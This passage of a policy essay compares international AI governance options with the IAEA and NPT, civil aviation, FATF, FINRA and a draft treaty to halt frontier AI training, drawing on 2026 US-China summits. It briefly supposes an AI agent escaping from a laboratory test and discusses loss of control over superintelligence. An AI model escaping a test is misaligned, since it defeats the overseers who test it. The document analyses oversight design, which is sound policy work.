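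The hardest dispute that autumn was with India. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, pointed out that countries needing the agency's help would live under permanent inspection, while countries with bombs would escape inspection because they would never need to ask for help. Several poorer countries compared safeguards to colonialism. Bhabha also objected to letting the agency decide how a country could use the plutonium its reactors made, since that could give outsiders leverage over an economy that ran on nuclear power.

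A vote was due on 19 October, and the Soviet Union now backed India. France and Switzerland proposed letting each country keep the material it considered necessary for its research and reactors. The American delegation consulted Washington over the weekend and accepted. In return, India stopped pressing its demand that the agency help only countries without military programmes. The conference then unanimously adopted the article on safeguards. Even if the United States and China agreed on the terms of an AI body, other countries could reasonably repeat Bhabha's complaint.

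### How inspection became the price of assistance

The IAEA was weak at first. David Fischer, who helped negotiate its Statute and worked at the agency for more than 20 years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that by 1958 it had become politically impracticable to begin some of the main tasks in the Statute. Countries could get reactors and fuel directly from the United States or the Soviet Union, so few needed the agency as a go-between. Its first safeguards rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

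After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union began to look for common ground on nuclear arms. Both also worried that more countries would get the bomb, since France had tested one in 1960 and China tested one in 1964. The existing safeguards covered individual plants and fuel shipments, and Fischer calls them "clearly inadequate" to prevent this spread. The result was the NPT of 1968, which Ireland had proposed about ten years earlier.

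The treaty bars its parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. In return for accepting inspection, that state could expect reactors, fuel and training, and some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs.

For this to work, all the main suppliers had to impose the condition. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. This confirmed what Bhabha himself had said in 1956, that any nuclear aid was potentially military aid. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Moscow could have undercut the others if it had sold reactors without inspections. In 2008 the exporters bent their rules to exempt India, which had never joined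 the NPT and still kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors.

In 1956 the Soviet Union tried to have the People's Republic of China admitted as a founding member of the IAEA, but could not get the two-thirds majority needed. By the time China joined in 1984, it had been a nuclear power for 20 years. An AI body could also begin without China, but it could not expect Chinese developers to pause their work until China joined.

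### What the leading powers gave up

The weapon states gave up very little. The NPT sets no deadline for their disarmament. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. Later reductions came mostly from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War.

An AI body would have to ask much more of its leading members. One can set out a government's choice roughly like this:

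value of joining = help received + restraint by others − freedom given up − secrets exposed

Nobody can put numbers on these terms, but they show why the choice differs so much between countries.

| Government | Help received | Restraint by others | Freedom given up | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, joining the IAEA | Little | Checks on countries without bombs | Almost none | Almost none |
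| State without nuclear weapons, joining the NPT | Reactors, fuel, training | Neighbours forgo the bomb too | The option of building a bomb | Some industrial information |
| Country without frontier laboratories, joining an AI body with inspectors | Chips, models, training | Checks on the leading developers | Little for now | Little |
| China, joining the same body | Perhaps more chips | Limits on American laboratories | Limits on its own laboratories | Training methods, chip supplies |
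| United States, joining the same body | Little | Limits on Chinese laboratories | Limits on its own laboratories | Training methods |

China and the United States would each benefit from inspections mainly because inspections would restrain the other. Each would therefore have to believe that inspectors could detect cheating, but the methods available for AI are still weak. Assistance could attract most other countries, but it would do little to attract these two, whose membership matters most.

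### What could an AI body offer?

Many governments would want assistance from an AI body. Organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with computing power, skills and institutions, and resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation.

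Belfield has the most developed plan for tying such help to rules. Under it, an International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and share the benefits of the technology. The testing institutes would first learn to evaluate frontier models and share their results, and governments would agree on common rules at AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies keep their published promises, test remote monitoring of chips, and eventually inspect data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or even decades, and notes that the IAEA did not have a model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s.

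A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would play the role of the NPT. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A non-compliant country could regain access by correcting the problem. The agreement would need only a few active members at first, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most chip trade would be unaffected, since Belfield and others have estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

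Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would be strong because stockpiling chips wouldn't protect a country for long. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a country without them soon falls behind. That is true of a country competing at the frontier, but improvements in training methods make it easier each year to reach a fixed level of capability with old chips. A country cut off in 2026 might fall behind the frontier and still be able to train a dangerous model in 2028.

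Belfield sometimes fails to distinguish safety standards from safeguards, for example when comparing shared evaluation methods to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". IAEA safeguards don't assess safety. The confusion obscures how large a step the plan takes in going from shared standards to safeguards, because governments could agree on how to test models without accepting inspectors or putting their chip supply at risk.

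Altman raised the related idea of offering access to those who follow the rules in his July article in the *Financial Times*. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a government could see this as a sales offer as well as an incentive for safety.

Such an offer would need a guarantee, because Washington has shown that it can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called this an "embargo" and argued that it damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The order makes a threat to withhold models believable, which any bargain based on access needs. But governments that follow the rules also need to trust that they will keep their access, and the order made that harder.

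The danger of a sudden cut-off is greater with AI than with nuclear fuel. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its operator time to find another supplier, but a company can shut foreign customers out of a model within minutes. The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 to reassure members that eligible countries can buy fuel if politics interrupts their normal supply. An AI agency could do something similar with a reserve of computing power outside any one government's control, though someone would have to pay to replace the chips every few years.

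Downloadable models avoid the problem, since nobody can take them back. But that also makes them useless for enforcing rules, because a supplier can't withdraw them as a punishment.

### Would the offer work on China?

Belfield thought the agency was more likely to be a group of US allies "without China", because general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage would probably keep China out. Including every country with frontier developers would reduce the risk that one of them undercut the rest on safety. The chip agreement would at least give China a way to get the controls relaxed, which existing American policy did not.

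Chinese developers would still gain from better chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own frontier chips. Smugglers would not go to such trouble to get American chips if buyers had equally good ones available. Even a company that can train competitive models on its current chips could serve more customers with more of them.

The case against this is that China has stayed close to the leading models without the offer. Its best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Part of that success may come from distillation, which American chip controls don't prevent. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally agreed that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng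 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report with contributors from Chinese companies and universities, argues that controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them.

Chinese commentators may be right about the effect on policy, though they have an obvious reason to play down controls that hurt. A government that expects Washington to tighten controls again will keep paying for its own chip industry, even if the chips are worse and cost more. Once it has built that industry, the American offer is worth less to it every year.

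The offer has another weakness when made to a rival. With safeguards in place, a nuclear exporter could sell a power reactor and have inspectors watch the plutonium. The same advanced chip can be used for medical research or for training a dangerous model, and there is no separate material to watch. If the United States sold China more chips in exchange for inspections, it would increase the capacity that the inspectors were supposed to limit. American officials who see China's chip shortage as a safeguard in itself are unlikely to make that trade.

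As a supplier of AI, China is more like the Soviet Union of the 1970s than a country seeking its first reactor. Its developers give away models nearly as good as the American ones. If the United States required inspections in exchange for access to its AI and China did not, many countries could use Chinese models and avoid the inspections. Any bargain based on access would need China to agree to impose the same conditions on its exports, as the Soviet Union did for nuclear goods.

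The US and Chinese governments might have a common interest, because neither wants a terrorist group or an unstable neighbour to have a model that can help build biological weapons. The US and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons for much the same reason, while building thousands of their own. Similar cooperation on AI would restrain other countries but not the American and Chinese frontier laboratories.

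### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The Trump administration at first rejected global governance of AI. In September 2025 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology. The president's voluntary review scheme of June 2026 allowed companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Because the administration would not require American companies to admit its own testers, it was very unlikely to require them to admit testers from an international agency.

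It was more willing to talk to China. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi discussed AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped make the two countries' dialogue on AI more practical, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

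In their written accounts of that summit, both governments said they wanted strategic stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two and found that they did not mean the same thing. The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Vague language can help two leaders end a meeting on good terms, but inspectors need a joint text with precise wording.

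At the September summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Shortly before the summit, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had called communication between the countries a "starting place", according to Capelouto's *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (2026).

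Like the early notification convention for nuclear accidents, the incident channel lets governments share a warning without letting anyone into a laboratory, but they need to agree on what counts as an incident. A radiation monitor in Sweden could detect a Soviet accident. No foreign instrument would show that an AI agent had escaped from a test in Shenzhen or San Francisco, so each government would depend on the other to report its own embarrassing incidents.

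The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that this was their third summit of the year. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account of the meeting called for AI to stay "always under human control".

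The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work.

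| Meeting in 2026 | Agreement on AI | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Start talks between the governments | Press reports |
| September, Washington | Channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments |
| November, Shenzhen | Some form of guardrails | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview; in no written statement |

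The military promise has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but would be at least as hard to verify. A foreign inspector who found an officer's approval on a strike order could not tell whether the officer had considered the target or simply accepted the software's choice.

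Trump's speech to the APEC leaders, also on 19 November, is a reason not to read too much into the talks. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he said, "We oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports the word as "globalist" rather than "robust". If the Turkish report is right, he was objecting to international rules in particular, which is also how Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) interpreted him. With either word, he was ruling out the kind of agency that OpenAI described in 2023.

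Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The administration seems to have moved from refusing to discuss shared limits to discussing them privately with one rival, but it still opposes a global regulator. This makes a bilateral arrangement more likely than it was in May, but an IAEA for AI would need a much larger change. BigGo Finance, a minor news site, reports that the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the leaders met.

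### Competing invitations

China has been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at the 2026 conference. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai.

Chinese officials describe the organisation as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. This resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation, but without the accompanying inspections. Poorer countries may find this the most attractive offer because it promises help with few obligations. China also presents itself as a supporter of the UN, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a UN-centred system for AI safety. An organisation based in Shanghai could contribute to such a system or compete with it.

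The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. After a meeting in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union and the Netherlands. Its declaration is not binding. The group is planning a system to track the origin of chip and critical mineral shipments, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. Belfield's chip agreement would need many of the same suppliers and similar records, but Pax Silica does not require buyers to follow any AI safety rules.

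Only the UN has brought everyone together, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. A scientific panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report but made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence. Governments have so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN can give countries a shared account of the risks, but it has no agreed rules for AI and no inspectors to check compliance.

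Britain wants to use the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
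- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third aim comes closest to verification, but the British government has not said who would choose the experts or what they could do if a developer refused them entry. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, a modest form of technical assistance that Britain can provide without chips from anyone else.

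In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both are already members. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken a statement's text, and G20 statements are not legally binding.

| Initiative | United States | China | What members would check |
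|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | No known inspections |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Outside | Origin of shipments, in a planned trial |
| UN Global Dialogue | Took part at working level | UN member | Nothing; a panel reviews the science |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Member | Outside | Models, with developers' consent or open weights |
| Manchester Compact | In the G20 | In the G20 | Developers' handling of risk, by independent experts |

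A state can belong to a rival group and still join a common body. In March 1956, while the Soviet Union was negotiating the IAEA Statute, it founded a nuclear research institute at Dubna with its allies, including China, and it remained a member of both organizations. But the Soviet Union and the United States had already agreed on the IAEA's purpose when the institute was founded, and as of 2026 the US and China have no such agreement on an AI body.

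### Can the body be US-led and include China?

OpenAI has asked at different times for American leadership, Chinese participation, tighter chip controls and cooperation among democracies, and some of these requests conflict with each other.

Export controls alone would not rule out Chinese membership. Western governments restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet Union from 1950 through a committee called CoCom, yet their officials sat with Soviet officials on the IAEA's Board from 1957. The Soviet Union could accept this because it had not joined the agency to obtain American technology. China might similarly join a body for reporting incidents and comparing tests while the chip controls stayed in place. But it would have much less reason to accept inspectors in return for "access" if the United States kept withholding the chips China most wanted.

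The IAEA's history also suggests a form of American leadership that rivals could accept. The United States proposed the agency, wrote the early drafts and was prepared to start without the Soviet Union, and an American, Sterling Cole, became the first Director General. Yet Soviet diplomats helped negotiate the final text, the Soviet Union had the same single vote on the Board as the United States, and the headquarters were in neutral Austria. China could accept a "US-led" AI body if that means the United States calls the first meeting and brings a draft, but almost certainly not if it means CAISI runs the secretariat under its current mandate.

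One way to combine OpenAI's positions would be to have two groups. Democratic countries would share secret tests and work on sensitive risks, while a wider group that included China would handle incident reports and basic methods of measurement. Belfield notes that the AI summits already worked roughly like this, with a large track that included China and a smaller one for US allies. This would protect secrets, but Chinese officials would see that the democratic group was making the important decisions, and they now have an organisation in Shanghai where they can make decisions themselves.

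A body that sets advisory standards and passes on warnings could probably attract both the US and China within a few years, since they have already agreed to the incident channel and each has institutes that test models. They are less likely to accept inspection of frontier laboratories, because neither government has publicly offered it, Trump opposes global rules, and China would be asked to reveal its methods and chip supplies to a body that its main rival wanted to lead.

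Fischer observed that countries with advanced nuclear industries limited the IAEA's role until something went wrong, as with Chernobyl and Iraq, and then expanded it. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face in a call for common standards, but the incident did not lead the US or China to offer each other access to their AI laboratories.

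## Would another institution be a better model?

Airlines almost everywhere follow the same basic safety rules, even though no international inspector can ground an unsafe airliner. National authorities inspect the airlines, and each government decides which foreign aircraft to admit. A similar arrangement for AI would not require the United States or China to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, the part of the IAEA model they are least likely to accept.

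### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards in areas such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance, but issues no licences itself. Its auditors check whether governments have proper aviation laws and can enforce them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how ICAO also helps countries fix the problems its auditors find. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

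The penalties come from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether foreign states meet ICAO standards, and it can bar airlines from those that don't. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A government with lax rules therefore risks cutting its airlines off from their most valuable routes.

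If AI governance worked this way, American officials would examine American laboratories, Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, and international auditors would examine the officials. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require each country to trust the other's regulator. A government racing for a lead in AI might gain from being lenient with its laboratories, whereas no government gains from letting its own airliners crash. A country can also refuse landing to a foreign airliner it is worried about, but a foreign model can reach users there over the internet.

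Within the United States, the FAA has a stronger power. It must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can later ground the whole fleet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have similar authority over AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

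Under OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, CAISI could only have recommended changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei's plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The government could already force a model off the market. That month, the Commerce Department's limits on foreign access made Anthropic briefly withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, SiliconANGLE reported. Export orders are poorly suited to this because they depend on who is using a model. Amodei wanted decisions to be based on an outside assessment of the four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

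The power to block releases depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and AI testers still lack the engineering knowledge that aviation and nuclear regulators rely on. It also wouldn't prevent accidents inside a laboratory before release, and it could keep a Chinese model out of the American market but not stop anyone from building it. Amodei thought the comparison with aircraft might not last. He wrote that the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and might then need more aggressive rules, though he considered it too early to design them.

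### Finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on publicity. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Evaluators review a country's laws and use a list of 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list. Foreign banks then treat business with those countries as risky, so they ask more questions, charge more or stay away. Many non-member governments also follow FATF's standards.

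A body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would not depend on the Security Council for penalties, as the IAEA does. A group of governments could start listing countries with poor AI oversight without waiting for a treaty. But FATF's lists work because banks fear heavy fines for handling criminal money, and users of a cheap or free model have no such fear. Iran and North Korea have also been on the black list for years without meeting its demands. The United States and China would be even harder to isolate, since few companies could afford to avoid either.

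The AI companies' own plan also draws on finance. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers in the United States.

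Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, to pay for skilled staff and the computing needed for large tests. That would help, since CAISI is short of money, but the companies would be paying their own examiners. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, so he has an interest in making that accusation, but a testing body run by three companies could easily write rules that suit those three.

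FINRA depends on the state more than the word "self-regulator" suggests. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. American law also requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before. The companies would need an act of Congress to copy FINRA properly, and even then the body would have no authority over developers in China.

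### Certifying states, with trade as the penalty

Trager and colleagues combined the aviation and finance models into a plan for an International AI Organization. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law and regulate its own companies. The organisation would check each country's law and enforcement and, if both were good enough, certify the country rather than individual companies or models.

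The paper suggests that a certified country should require licences for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for companies that use large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries or rely on such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, much as under Belfield's chip agreement. In the strictest version, a country would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. This requirement is a clever way to get governments to enforce the rules. They are usually slow to punish a violator because punishment is costly and each hopes the others will do it, but under this plan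 a government that failed to act would lose its own access to the market.

The paper cites a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. It also admits that if one of the largest markets left, other countries could follow and the strict version could fall apart.

Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. This plan would expose fewer secrets, because the inspectors in each laboratory would work for that country's government. But the people who write the standards would still need to know a good deal about how the best models work, so some secrets could still leak.

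The trade penalty looks much harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft has a country of registration, but a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car part. As more industries use AI, a ban on everything made with it would come close to a ban on all trade, which governments might never dare to impose. The plan also leaves out military AI, where it predicts slower progress, so a government could move a dangerous project into its armed forces. The United States could not have qualified in late 2026, because it had no compulsory licences for frontier models.

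### Does a standard have to be enforceable?

The heads of the leading AI companies made their case for common standards to governments at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the offer, but that they and civil society should help write the standards and companies should have to obey them. It said that voluntary compliance would produce "only a suggestion, not a standard".

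The commentary cites as precedents FATF and the Basel Committee, which sets rules for how much capital banks must hold. (It says the committee was founded after the 2008 financial crisis, but central banks founded it in 1974. The crisis led to its stricter Basel III rules.) The Basel Committee has no legal power over any bank, so national regulators enforce what it agrees.

The IAEA's safety standards work in much the same way, which suggests that Brookings's distinction is slightly off. An international AI standard could be voluntary and still be strict in practice if the countries with frontier laboratories made it law. OpenAI's September standards leave that choice to each government, so their value depends almost entirely on whether Congress makes them law.

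Brookings was also concerned mainly with competition. Its proposed standards would stop the largest companies from using their control of models and computing power to shut out competitors. Even if governments enforced those standards perfectly, they would do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, surveyed the options more widely. It listed the jobs an international body might do and grouped them into four types of institution.

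| Type | Precedents | Job | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA, ICAO, FATF | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries; the IAEA's fuel bank | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
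| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Carry out joint research on making AI safe | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

The IAEA belongs mainly to the second type, along with ICAO and FATF, the aviation and finance bodies that people often present as alternatives to it. These institutions differ in how closely they check countries' compliance. The least intrusive method is self-reporting by governments, as under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and FATF go further by reviewing a country's laws and their enforcement. IAEA safeguards, which include on-site inspections, are the most intrusive. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues expected agreement to become harder to reach as checks became more intrusive. The IAEA's fuel bank belongs to the third type because it gives countries access to a technology.

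Altman's July proposal also combines a commission, a governance organisation and a collaborative. SiliconANGLE reported that the forum he described would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", set standards, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for the first type. Scientists review published research for the panel, which does none of its own. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but any changes they make must be consistent with the scientists' full report. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. This process gives rival governments an account of the problem that none can easily dismiss, without requiring them to give anything up.

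An AI panel would have far fewer papers to review, and much of the best evidence would be inside companies. The IPCC also takes about six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, which is far too slow for AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up better. The UN's new AI panel, which produced its first report within months, may be a step in that direction. Agreement on the science also doesn't guarantee action. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990.

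### A treaty to halt frontier development

Under all of these models, companies could go on building more capable systems as long as they followed the rules. Some researchers think that no rules could make this safe, because nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than people. They think governments should first agree to stop building more capable systems, and that inspectors would be needed only to check that everyone had stopped. The IAEA's main safeguards work is similar, since its inspectors verify a promise that states made in the NPT.

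The most detailed version is a draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their treaty would set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
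|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only with approved methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
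| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect |
| Making or selling AI chips | Monitoring from the factory to a declared facility |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer | Prohibited |

People could go on using existing AI models during the halt, which its proposers think might have to last for decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Each member would have a veto, which no state has on the IAEA's Board. A technical body would run the inspections, and the American and Chinese governments would also make their own checks. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside could face export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their AI projects.

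The limit is low. DeepSeek's V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. The authors wanted a margin because algorithms keep improving, and the limit on unmonitored chips shows why they need one. On their assumptions, 16 H100 chips would take 731 days to perform 10^24 operations. If developers kept finding better methods, the time to reach the same capability would shrink:

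days needed = 731 ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(years since the treaty)

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which would cut the time to 81 days after two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold gain, which would cut it to 20 days. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research, but they see no other way to keep the limit on compute meaningful.

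The research ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to verify. The authors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they hope verification will be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That has become less plausible since they wrote. By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, and the treaty would let people keep using those models. The authors accept that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

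The treaty's great advantage over the other models is that "do not train above this number" gives inspectors a far clearer rule than "keep the risk acceptable". If superintelligence is as dangerous as the authors believe, the treaty is also the only option here that deals with the danger directly. But the drawbacks would be very large, and the authors acknowledge most of them. The world would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers.

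They also concede that the political will does not exist. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so they propose starting with measures that build trust and adding the limits in stages. The companies moved a little closer to this position in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported.

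### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Most researchers who study the IAEA as a model don't want to copy it. The agency came up often in the 43 works that Hatz reviewed in 2025, but most analyses stressed its limits. They pointed out that it has trouble with enforcement, that institutions move more slowly than AI does, and that no event has yet given governments a shared sense of danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Several works recommended combining functions from different bodies.

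Hatz found that the comparison is useful even to people who doubt that AI is much like nuclear technology. They can borrow concepts from it, as some strategists did when they adapted nuclear deterrence into the idea that rival powers could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan. The comparison makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss too, because governments once seriously debated that plan. The draft halt treaty, for example, has a preamble modelled on the NPT's.

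This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but if finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful lesson, almost any comparison will count as useful. The review included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, so it can't show how many researchers reject the comparison altogether.

### Which jobs need a single authority?

Several bodies could share much of the work. Scientific assessment is probably better kept separate from negotiation, so that governments have less reason to interfere with the findings. Many organizations can do safety research and help poorer countries, and some overlap between them would do little harm. National regulators could license and inspect companies while an international body audited the regulators, as in aviation. Different groups could write standards for different uses of AI, though countries with frontier laboratories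 would need a common minimum standard for the most dangerous models. Governments could share incident warnings through several channels if they all used the same severity scale.

A binding limit on frontier development, by contrast, requires someone to set one threshold for everybody and change it as algorithms improve. One body also has to keep the register of chips, because with two registers a government could declare the same chips in both and hide others. Many groups, including rival intelligence agencies, can gather the evidence, and governments would still decide on the punishment. But a single authority should rule on whether a country has broken the agreement, since a government that could choose between two authorities would accept the more lenient ruling.
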